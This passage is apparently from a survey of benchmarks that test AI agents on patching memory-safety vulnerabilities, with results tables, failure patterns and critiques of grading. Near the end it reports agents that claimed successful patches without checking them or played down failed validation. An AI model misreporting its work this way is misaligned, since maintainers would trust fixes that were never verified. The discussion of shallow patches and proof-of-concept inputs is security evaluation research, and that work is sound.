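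The benchmarks combine the checks differently. SEC-bench's entry here follows Shen and colleagues' comparison.

| Benchmark | Original PoC | Variants of the PoC | Project's own tests | Separate developer's test | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Northwestern reliability study | Yes, ten runs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AutoPatchBench | Yes | From wide fuzzing | No | No | Function states |
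| PatchBench | Yes | From fuzzing near the PoC and more widely | Yes | No | Program output |

### Likeness to the official patch

Measuring how closely the agent's patch resembles the official one would take much less work, since nothing has to be run. But this test can accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in code from the developers' versions, and some changed a different part of the program. Requiring identical text would have rejected all 45, a quarter of the correct patches.

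A single wrong number can also make a patch fail. In mruby the important part of the fix is the number 13, and a patch with 12 in its place would look almost identical but leave the bug. Shen and colleagues use a similarity score to look for fixes that a model remembers from training. The score replaces constants with placeholders, so it would rate the right and wrong versions of the mruby fix almost the same. That suits a search for remembered code, and Shen and colleagues state that a high score doesn't mean the patch is correct.

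Official patches often contain other changes, such as tidied code or a new comment. An agent that left these out would lose points for doing only what the task required.

### Missed paths and faulty references

A patch that passes every check in PatchBench may still be wrong. Shen and colleagues reviewed two agents' accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of those from Codex, and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, a system built for DARPA's competition, left the root cause partly unfixed. None of the generated inputs exercised the ways these patches changed the program's state. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes the same point about patches that pass fuzzing, regression tests and the PoC, which may still leave the fault reachable by another path.

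Longer fuzzing would find some of these paths. Shen and colleagues also suggest symbolic execution, which uses the conditions in the code to work out what input would reach a particular line. Testers could aim it at the lines the agent changed. But an input can reach only the code the fuzz target calls, as with the comment search in the image library.

The reference patch may also be wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with about 7% failing to fix the vulnerability completely and 5% introducing a new one. In one ARVO case from Skia, a graphics library, the supposed fix deletes a setting that controls the size of a data type. The fuzz target then interprets its input file differently, so the old PoC no longer produces the input that caused the crash. The memory error remains, but the case passes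 the usual test of a crash before the fix and none after.

A faulty reference patch R distorts both of PatchBench's conditions. If R still crashes on some variants of the PoC, those variants drop out of the crashing group, and a patch that fixes only as much as R does will pass. If R gives a wrong output, a patch that gives the right one will fail. Shen and colleagues try to prevent this by inspecting the reference patch for every task. They discard a task if the official patch doesn't address the root cause, and remove unrelated changes from the remaining patches.

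Outside a benchmark, a maintainer with a newly discovered vulnerability has neither a reference patch nor a developer's test, because both come with the fix. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's output with the vulnerable program's instead. They acknowledge that this check is weaker, since a correct patch sometimes changes the output on purpose. In mruby, the comparison would miss a silent mistake that the agent's patch shares with the old version, and it would flag the official fix for correcting that mistake.

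The maintainer can still run the PoC, its variants and the regression tests, and have an expert read the patch. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the current backlog of vulnerabilities. Attacking the patch, as *P2Patch* does, doesn't require a correct version to compare with. But if the attacks fail, the maintainer learns only that this attacker failed to bypass the patch in the time it had.

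## How many patches that stop the crash really fix the fault?

SEC-bench counts a patch as a success if the original PoC no longer crashes the program. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on 300 SEC-bench tasks, with a limit of $5 per task, and it passed 97.3% of them by that measure.

They also found that 81% of the agent's patches changed a function on the crash stack. In the 92 tasks where the maintainers had made their fix somewhere else, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the crash stack and passed. Some of these may be good repairs, since a fault can have more than one. Others are probably like the mruby patch that left the compiler's wrong number in place. Rerunning the PoC gives the same result for both kinds. PatchBench separates them with extra checks on PoC variants, harmless inputs and unit tests, and it uses only bugs whose cause is far from the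 crash.

### Bugs whose cause is off the crash stack

To choose the tasks, Shen and colleagues took vulnerabilities from ARVO and listed the functions that each official fix had changed. They ran the PoC and recorded two call stacks, one from the moment the program first reached a changed function and one from the crash. They kept a vulnerability only if none of the changed functions was on the crash stack and the two stacks had little in common:

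```
overlap = functions on both stacks / functions on either stack     (at most 1/2)
```

The bug in the invented image library would qualify. Its proper fix belongs in `read_header`, and when the program reaches that function, the stack contains `read_header` and `fuzz_target`. At the crash, the stack contains `copy_comment` and `fuzz_target`. The two stacks share one of three distinct functions, so the overlap is 1/3. If the proper fix belonged in `copy_comment`, the two stacks would be identical and the bug would not qualify.

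Shen and colleagues then moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent couldn't simply reproduce the published fix. This gave 213 tasks in 32 C and C++ projects.

The agent gets the project, the PoC, the sanitizer report, a command to compile the program and another to rerun the PoC. Its instructions are to fix the root cause. They also include the sentence "a valid fix eliminates any sanitizer errors or crashes", which may encourage the agent to stop as soon as the PoC no longer triggers an error.

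### Results for eleven agents

Each agent could spend up to five dollars per task, except Atlantis, which runs four groups of agents at once and could spend twenty. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck come from DARPA's competition, and the other eight are general coding agents. The figures are percentages of the 213 tasks.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops the PoC and its variants | Keeps correct behaviour | Passes everything |
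|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
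| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks and passed every check in 45.3%, so about 55% of the patches that stopped the crash also passed all the other checks. A benchmark that only reran the PoC would have reported a score 1.83 times as high as one that ran every check.

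Testing patches only against the PoC also hides differences between models. In the same harness, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were two points apart on the PoC but 16 points apart on the full set of checks. GPT-5 scored much higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the PoC, although Gemini solved slightly more tasks.

Codex wrote 207 patches that stopped the PoC, and 126 of them passed every other check. With 33 of the remaining 81, the program still crashed on a variant of the PoC. The other 48 blocked every crashing input the fuzzers had found and failed only on harmless inputs or unit tests, so more fuzzing for crashes would have missed most of Codex's bad patches.

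Raising the budget to $25 per task only lifted Codex from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all of that gain came within the first $15. All eleven agents failed on the same 67 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark. The models all ran at a medium reasoning setting, and a higher setting might help more than a larger budget.

OpenAI helped fund this research with gifts, and its models took the top two places. Their lead over Claude Code is within the margin of error, which is nearly seven points either way for a score near 59%.

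### Four ways to stop a crash without fixing it

Shen and colleagues read the patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, and sorted them into four patterns.

The most common failure was a patch that only added a guard where the program crashed, such as a bounds check or an early return. This accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures and 47 of Claude Code's 87. In RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, Codex's patch enlarged an array just before the point where the program had written past its end. That array no longer overflowed, but the bad values that caused the overflow could still reach other arrays later in the program.

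In the second pattern, the agent also changes the wrong place, but its patch stops the variants and the program then produces wrong output. Assimp, a library for loading 3D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces of a model without advancing its counter, and the program then wrote past the end of a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the library now returned a different number of faces and a different layout from the reference version.

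Some agents delete the code that crashes. This can be correct, for instance when a program releases the same memory twice and the second release must be removed. But in nDPI, which identifies network traffic, Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections, so the PoC could no longer crash that code because the feature was gone.

The fourth pattern, a check so broad that it rejects valid input, was less frequent. Agents more often make their checks too narrow. The defensive patch for PHP's `range()` is an example of the fourth pattern, since it rejects a call that PHP is supposed to accept.

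### Why 59% is not a general repair rate

Only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench tasks had official fixes outside the crash stack, and PatchBench uses only bugs of this kind. When the fault is on the crash stack, the sanitizer report lists the function to change, and a check at the point of the crash may be the proper repair. Otherwise, the agent has to trace a bad value back to the code that produced it, which may have finished running long before the crash. The requirement that the two stacks overlap by at most half makes this even harder.

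PatchBench has no ordinary tasks for comparison, so its results don't give a general rate. As a hypothetical illustration, if Codex correctly repaired 90% of bugs on the crash stack and 59% of the rest, it would repair about 80% of a mixture like SEC-bench's. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that general coding agents with the best models also do well on the vulnerabilities planted for DARPA's competition.

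PatchBench selects bugs that are harder to trace than SEC-bench's, but this had no visible effect on the PoC check. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench and stopped 97.2% of PatchBench's PoCs.

### Three generations of Claude

The Northwestern study covers more kinds of software. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, with 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Many are not memory errors. One Go package for reading compressed files could be made to consume input without limit, and another, which removes dangerous code from web pages, compared tag names incorrectly. The researchers accepted a bug only if the project could be built and tested in under half an hour and the official fix came with a developer's test.

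To see how repair changes as models improve, they ran three Claude models in the open-source harness OpenCode. The agent had half an hour and got a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes the developer's test | Crash-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
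| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developer's test. The regression tests caught almost none of these failures, and newer models did no better on the regression tests than the oldest model.

Le and colleagues conclude that models have improved much faster at stopping the PoC than at satisfying the developers' tests. Their data support this only if one counts the failures that remain. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7, PoC failures fell by 56%, from 25 to 11, while developer's-test failures fell by 30%, from 63 to 44. Models therefore have much less room left to improve on the PoC check. Measured by pass rate, they improved more on the developers' tests, with a gain of 16.9 points against 12.5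 for the PoC, so the gap between the two rates shrank.

The gap widened from 33.9 points with Sonnet 4 to 36.6 with Sonnet 4.5, then fell to 29.5 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 passed 14 more developer tests than Sonnet 4.5, which had passed only five more than Sonnet 4. That five-test difference could be chance, given single runs on 112 bugs.

The gap was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4 stopped the PoC in 23 of 25 cases but passed the developer's test in 9. The C and C++ bug descriptions include a sanitizer's crash report, which Le and colleagues note already shows where the crash occurred. That may make a guard there the easiest patch to write.

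### Tests that reject good patches

The gap between patches that stop the crash and patches that also pass the developer's test may be smaller than measured, because that test can fail a good patch that differs from the maintainers' own.

The best evidence that tests can reject correct patches comes from ordinary software repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 non-security tasks from Python projects, scored with tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious problems in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features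 that the description never mentioned.

In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original developer chose that name, and the task description doesn't contain it. A patch with the same function under another name would fail before any test ran.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason for a model to keep failing. If the other tasks are sound, the 82 or so flawed ones make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Faulty tests also affected results on *cve bench*, a much smaller test of vulnerability repair that ran five models on 20 real vulnerabilities. After its author corrected the tests, each model's solve rate rose by three to seven points, but the order of the models did not change.

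Le and colleagues' tests have the same origin as those in SWE-bench, so the objection applies to them too. They found a clear case in Fiber, a Go web framework, where the agent repaired the bug correctly but also added its own test to an existing test file. The maintainers' test changes the same file, so the scoring program could no longer insert it and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected about 32% of cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now prevent them by restoring the original test files before adding the developer's test, but this doesn't fix tests that are too narrow. They ask readers to treat the pass rate on the developer's tests as a lower bound on patch quality.

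If 59.4% of the 33 rejected Opus 4.7 patches were actually good, about 13 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash would be bad, or about an eighth instead of a third. This estimate is probably too generous to the model, because Le and colleagues excluded bugs whose fixes added no meaningful test. Only a hand review of the 33 could establish how many are good.

PatchBench is less exposed to this problem because it compares the program's output, so a function's name doesn't matter. Hand review found that all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison were wrong. Fifteen repaired the wrong place and left or introduced wrong behaviour, and three rejected valid input. PatchBench also makes errors in the other direction, accepting patches that leave part of the root cause in place. This happened with 9 of the 126 Codex patches.

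This leaves 30 Codex patches that stopped all the known crashes but failed a unit test or caused a new sanitizer error on a harmless input. If all 30 were good, Codex would score 73% instead of 59%, still 24 points below its PoC score. If all 30 were bad and the 9 incomplete patches also no longer counted as successes, it would score 55%. The true figure for these tasks is probably in the lower part of that range, because the output check, where a false alarm seemed most likely, raised no false alarms for Codex. The researchers judged their own benchmark, so an outside review would be stronger evidence.

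### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

A third study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a much lower figure. 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and access, used the study to launch a research unit, Off-by-1 Labs. The study covers six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026, recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. Each official fix changes several files, functions or code paths. The six include Copy Fail, which lets an ordinary Linux user gain privileges they should not have, and flaws in Chrome, the mail server Exim and Google's Gemini command-line tool.

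ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three working modes (a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking script, and free exploration). The prompts varied in style and accuracy, and some gave the model the wrong cause or a wrong direction for the fix. Of the 6,480 patches, the researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked for the official fix.

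The results for the remaining 6,080 are in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability, with no harmful change to the program | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

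The researchers expected a clean-fix rate above 67%. The rate was 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so wrong information in the prompts explains only part of the shortfall.

1Password also judged more than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability to be fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications in Java, user input could reach an expression evaluator that could run an attacker's code. Both models often patched this by neutralising certain characters in the input. A proper fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so that it no longer matters which characters get through.

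These figures are weaker evidence than the number of patches suggests. All 6,080 patches are for the same six bugs, and the clean-fix rate varied so much between bugs that a different six could have produced a very different average. The researchers also picked bugs that needed complicated fixes.

A larger problem is that models graded the patches for the headline figures. The model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an openly hostile blog post, draws attention to figures from the paper's later pages. The automatic grade agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, 248 patches had the same bug as the kernel maintainers' first fix, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. The graders used that first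 fix as their standard and caught the bug in 24 of the 248 patches.

That error makes the models look better than they were. If the graders had counted all 224 missed patches as clean fixes, correcting that would lower the rate from 26.0% to about 22%. The graders could also have marked good patches as bad in some of their disagreements with human reviewers, so the overall error could go either way. The study has no human comparison, and on Copy Fail the experts' first attempt would not have counted as a clean fix either.

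Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also reports arithmetic errors and missing references to earlier work, including AutoPatchBench, and asks 1Password for a correction or retraction. The security company Trail of Bits has published a separate rebuttal. Hussain points out that Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that FLAWED criticises, and that FLAWED's authors used to work at Trail of Bits, as Hussain did. Trail of Bits also built Buttercup, so both sides have commercial interests or their own work to defend.

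After publication, critics told 1Password that its limits on tools and cost may have held the models back. The company says its next question is whether stronger checking would change the outcome. It has released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, so anyone can regrade them.

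## What happens when discovery, proof and repair are tested as one task?

Most patching tests start from a bug that someone else has found, but in CyberGym-E2E's end-to-end setting the agent also has to find the bug. Shi and colleagues report results for the first 615 tasks and for the expanded set of 920.

### What the agent receives

In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the source code, the scripts that build and test it, and a prompt asking for two files, a PoC and a patch. It doesn't get the original PoC, the crash report or the maintainers' fix. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent should first identify which fuzz target the task uses, then work out how that target passes input bytes to the library, look for memory errors, write and test a PoC, and finally repair the code. The prompt also includes tips, such as starting with an input of 10 to 50 bytes, and a rule against looking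 up information online.

The name of the fuzz target is a useful hint. A project can have many fuzz targets, and the task uses the one through which the original PoC reached the recorded vulnerability, so the agent can ignore code that this target never calls. A maintainer searching for unknown bugs doesn't have this hint.

During the run, the agent can check its work as often as the budget allows. A validation script rebuilds the project, runs the agent's PoC and tests its patch if there is one. These checks can be slow. The prompt tells the agent to allow twenty minutes for one, and a standard run lasts ninety minutes. The agent can't edit the project's tests or the files that build and run them.

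In the patch-only setting, which uses the same projects, the patch must stop the original PoC and pass the regression tests.

Shi and colleagues also gave two models a second run on the tasks they had failed. The new run started with a summary of the first and an explanation of why validation had failed. This raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, running without a cost limit, from 34.1% to 41.2%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%. The researchers credit the feedback, saying that agents mostly repeat their mistakes without it. But they compared one attempt with two, which doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second try.

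Repeated attempts may help agents find more vulnerabilities. In the Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 62.9% of individual trials, but it found 80.3% of the 304 vulnerabilities in at least one of three trials.

### The four stages

CyberGym-E2E checks each run in four stages, and a run can pass a stage only if it has passed all the earlier ones. Suppose the vulnerability on record for the invented image library is the false length, but the agent instead notices that `read_header` reads the first byte of a file without checking that the file isn't empty.

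| Stage | What the check requires | The agent's run on the image library |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The agent's PoC crashes the unpatched project | Pass: an empty file causes a bad read |
| S2 | The agent's patch stops that crash | Pass: the patch rejects empty files |
| S3 | The regression tests still pass | Pass: the library still reads "cat" |
| S4 | The patch also stops the original PoC | Fail: the file that starts with 200 still crashes |

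CyberGym would reject the empty file, but CyberGym-E2E never runs the agent's PoC on the maintainers' fixed version, so any sanitizer crash satisfies S1.

S3 is the official measure of success. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research group behind the benchmark, defends this choice because the task never specifies which vulnerability to find and real projects contain several. The agent in the table found and repaired a real bug, as the prompt asked. S4 only measures whether that bug was the one in the benchmark's records.

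S4 is an imperfect measure even of that, because it tests the patch and doesn't compare the two bugs. One root cause can produce several different crashes, as Shi and colleagues point out. An agent might find the recorded fault by another route, guard only that route, and fail S4. A broad patch could also stop the original PoC by accident.

### Results under the common limit

All rows use a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task, except the last, which has no cost limit. The last two columns are ratios calculated from the published results in the other columns.

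| Model and harness | Tasks | Patch-only | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S3 ÷ S1 | S4 ÷ S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% | 21.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 77% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 59% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 615 | 68.9% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 58% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 6.5% | 69% | 31% |
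| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% | 76% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 37.9% | 15.7% | 95% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 22.2% | 97% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.8% | 20.5% | 92% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 920 | 85.8% | 66.3% | 65.0% | 62.6% | 26.2% | 94% | 42% |

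The best S3 score rose from 22.6% to 65.9% between the two rounds, while the best patch-only score rose by less than five points. The rounds used different task sets, so the difficulty may have changed somewhat, but that could hardly explain why the best S3 score nearly tripled.

In the first round, Opus 4.5 did best on the patch-only test but not overall. It was expensive to run, and the cost limit cut off more than half of its runs. GPT-5.2-Codex was the weakest at patching but produced the most PoCs.

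Newer models have mostly appeared on other tests. Vals AI had results for 48 model entries by November 2026, but its CyberBench sets PoCs and patches as separate tasks, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can do one after the other. Some low scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got 41.07%, the score a model would get by solving 46 of the 56 patching tasks and none of the 60 PoC tasks, if the two parts are weighted equally. It spent about four minutes per task, and refusals count as failures, so it probably refused to write PoCs. In a chained test, a model that refused to write PoCs would score zero for repair too.

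### Why GPT-5.4 repairs 97% of what it finds

GPT-5.4 wrote a working PoC for about 625 of the 920 tasks and passed S3 on about 606 of those. That 97% completion rate is ten points higher than its patch-only score, even though in the patch-only setting it had the PoC and crash report from the start.

The main reason is probably selection, since the agent chooses the bug in the end-to-end setting, while the benchmark chooses it in the patch-only setting. An agent is likely to understand a bug it can find, and therefore to be able to repair it. If the first bug is hard to fix, the agent can drop it and look for another. The check is also easier to pass, because the patch only has to stop an input the agent wrote itself.

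A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the bugs were the same in both settings, which they aren't. GPT-5.4 would then have repaired 97% of the 67.9% it could find. To reach 87.1% overall, it would need to repair about 66% of the ones it couldn't find:

```
repaired among found      = 65.9 / 67.9                  ≈ 97%
repaired among not found  = (87.1 − 65.9) / (100 − 67.9) ≈ 66%
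```

So 97% is not the chance that GPT-5.4 would repair a bug that someone handed to it.

The older models don't show the same pattern. Opus 4.5 repaired 77% of the bugs it proved, compared with 82.3% of the bugs it was given, probably because it often ran out of money after finding a bug. Sonnet 4.5's drop from 77.4% to 59% is harder to explain, since extra time and money barely helped it.

The completion rate also depends on how strict S2 and S3 are. The regression tests lowered GPT-5.4's rate by only 0.3 points, or about three tasks. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the passing patches were shallow, though they don't give an exact number. These patches added a guard where the sanitizer reported the crash but didn't fix the underlying fault. They still count as successes because the benchmark checks patches only by running the code. Shi and colleagues suggest adding an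 AI judge for patch quality and recommend that people review the patches before using them.

Shallow patches are probably less common in CyberGym-E2E than on PatchBench, because agents in CyberGym-E2E can choose easier bugs than the ones Shen and colleagues selected. But the end-to-end prompt may encourage shallow patches. It tells the agent to identify the root cause and then "Create a minimal fix (bounds check, NULL check, size validation)", and the agent can add any of these checks at the point of the crash.

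It can be hard to tell a shallow patch from a good one that changes different code from the maintainers' fix. Vals AI publishes two examples. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the program read memory it had already released. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed a lookup in the file where the symptom appeared, and its patch failed the security check. GPT-5.5 passed by correcting how another file manages the lifetime of that data. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, three models passed with a small change to the code for one type of card, while the maintainers made a broader change in two other files. The three small patches are correct by the same behavioural standard, but S3 cannot test whether they would protect against the same flaw in another card.

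### Is discovery the bottleneck?

Shi and colleagues conclude that finding the vulnerability, not repairing it, is the main obstacle. At first sight their figures support this, since 94% of GPT-5.4's failures and 93% of Opus 4.5's occurred at S1.

But S1 covers two jobs, since an agent must find a fault and also write an input that reaches it. An agent that spots a missing check but can't build a valid file to reach it fails S1, as does an agent that finds nothing. In some of the failed runs that the researchers read, the agent had found the right region of code but couldn't trace the path from the input to the fault. On CyberGym, where the agent gets a description of the fault, Opus 4.5 solved 50.6% of tasks in early 2026. The tasks and limits were different, but this suggests that writing the PoC was a large part of the difficulty for models of that generation.

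In an independent check, OpenSSF ran five agents on 51 vulnerabilities from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, with up to eight hours to find each one, two hours to fix it and $30 of model use per trial. It counted a vulnerability as found or fixed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three trials.

| Agent | Found, of 51 | Fixed, of those found | Lost at finding | Lost at fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
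| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 42 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 43 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 29 | 20 | 2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 28 | 21 | 2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 16 | 28 | 7 |

OpenSSF calls finding the main differentiator, which is true of the differences between agents. The three smaller models also failed most of their tasks at that stage. The two strongest agents, though, failed as many tasks at fixing as at finding, or one more. These numbers are small, and having three trials and a larger budget helps discovery most. Discovery still looks like the bottleneck for weaker agents and short runs, but less clearly so for strong agents with time to search. Finding cost far more than fixing for every agent. Opus 4.6 spent an average of $10.91 per trial on finding and $1.19 on fixing.

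OpenSSF's repair test also supports the patch-only scores. It used different vulnerabilities and required each patch to stop variants of the PoC as well as the PoC itself. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86.3% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 87.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.6%, all within four points of their CyberGym-E2E patch-only results. Some trials also gave the agent the commit that introduced the bug, which may have made up for the stricter check.

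### A description that should not have been there

Shi and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen runs by Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to see how agents worked. They report that a typical successful run begins with the agent reading the vulnerability description and picking out function names, file paths and the type of fault. They also say that some runs gave up early because the description had too little detail. This is odd, because the end-to-end setting is supposed to withhold any description.

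The prompt printed in the appendix doesn't contain a description, and only the project name changes from task to task. The paper's worked example doesn't fit the benchmark either. It shows an agent finding a memory error in `ReadMNGImage`, a function in the image-processing program GraphicsMagick, which is not among the benchmark's 139 listed projects. The CyberGym example in which GPT-4.1 built a shortened MNG file involved a function of the same name, and that task did supply a description. The most likely explanation is that this passage describes runs from CyberGym or from an earlier version of the new benchmark.

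The S4 results make it unlikely that the scored runs included bug descriptions. An agent that had read about a particular bug would usually go after that bug, but 60% of Opus 4.5's successes left the original PoC still working. If the runs had included descriptions, S1 would measure reproduction instead of discovery, and the headline finding would not hold.

For comparison, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a full CyberGym run in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, did have descriptions. Its final PoC crashed the pre-patch version in 1,435 tasks. If every doubtful case involved a different bug, those cases would make up 17% of the crashes. GLM-5.3 is newer than Opus 4.5, so the comparison is rough, but the difference between the two figures is large.

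The observations about failed runs probably hold either way. Some agents lacked specialist knowledge, such as cryptography or processor emulation. Others filled their working memory with large files and long outputs, or gave up after a few wrong guesses. Some tried arbitrary inputs instead of analysing the code systematically.

Agents also overstated their results. Some reported a successful patch without checking it, and others stressed the steps that had worked and played down the failed validation. The researchers don't say how often this happened. The overstatements didn't affect the scores, because the scoring scripts ignore the agent's own account, but they would have misled a maintainer who saw only the agent's final message. Mierczuk and colleagues, whose patches were for known vulnerabilities, recommend that engineers who know the code oversee any automated repair.

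### Should any bug count?

GPT-5.4 found and repaired some bug in a project 65.9% of the time (S3), but only about a third of those successes also stopped the original PoC (S4). How close discovery is to being solved depends heavily on which measure is used. The gap between the patch-only score and S3 was 63 points for Opus 4.5 and 21 for GPT-5.4, while the gap between the patch-only score and S4 shrank only from 75 points to 65.

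Old versions of software make S3 easier. Each task uses a version from before the recorded fix, which also contains every other bug that nobody had fixed yet. If a project has ten bugs and an agent has an independent 10% chance of finding each, it will find at least one about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). With only one bug in the project, the same agent would succeed 10% of the time.

S3 is the right measure for some purposes. An attacker needs only one way in, and a maintainer is glad of any real bug that an agent finds and fixes. Refusing credit for these bugs, as CyberGym's level 0 does, would also penalize agents for good work. But S3 is misleading when read as the chance that an agent would have caught a given flaw before an attacker did. S4 is the better measure for a company that wants to know whether an AI agent's audit leaves anything dangerous behind.

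Even S4 probably understates the chance of finding a given bug, because the agent has no reason to continue after its first success. Berkeley RDI suggests telling agents to keep searching and repair every vulnerability they can find. S4 would then come closer to that chance, and the number of extra bugs found would show how many others the old versions contain.

S4 also ranks the models differently. GPT-5.4 was 22 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at S3 but less than two points ahead at S4, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 without a cost limit did better than either at S4. GPT-5.4 seems to have been much better than Gemini at finding some bug, but not clearly better at finding the recorded one.

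Even when an agent is given a description of a bug, it may trigger a different one. Ding and Wu checked whether each of the 1,286 PoCs that passed CyberGym's test in the GLM-5.3 run had triggered the bug behind the original crash report. They assumed it had when the PoC's crash report closely matched the original, and used an AI model to trace the cause in the source code for nearly all the others. They found that 89 PoCs triggered a different bug and 10 lacked enough evidence. Excluding these 99 lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

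One of the 89 was for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges the letters of a font into text. The recorded bug was in the code for one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3's input triggered a different bug, a missing check in the parser for another font format. The input passed because the patched version also happened to fix that bug.

The same study also casts doubt on CyberGym's bug descriptions and fixes. In 110 of its 1,507 tasks, the description and the selected fix both concern a different fault from the one in the original crash report, so following the instructions may lead an agent to the wrong bug. In another 178, the fixed version still seems to contain part of the original fault. That is about ten times the number of incomplete fixes that CyberGym itself confirmed. An AI model did most of this audit by reading code, and Ding and Wu say that the verdicts on individual PoCs need independent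 checking. S4 avoids both problems because it needs only the original PoC, not a description or the maintainers' fixed version.

BountyBench, by Zhang and colleagues, scores Detect, where the agent looks for any flaw, separately from Exploit, where the task names one. The benchmark can also give the agent progressively more information about the flaw, which moves the task gradually from finding a zero-day to attacking a known weakness.

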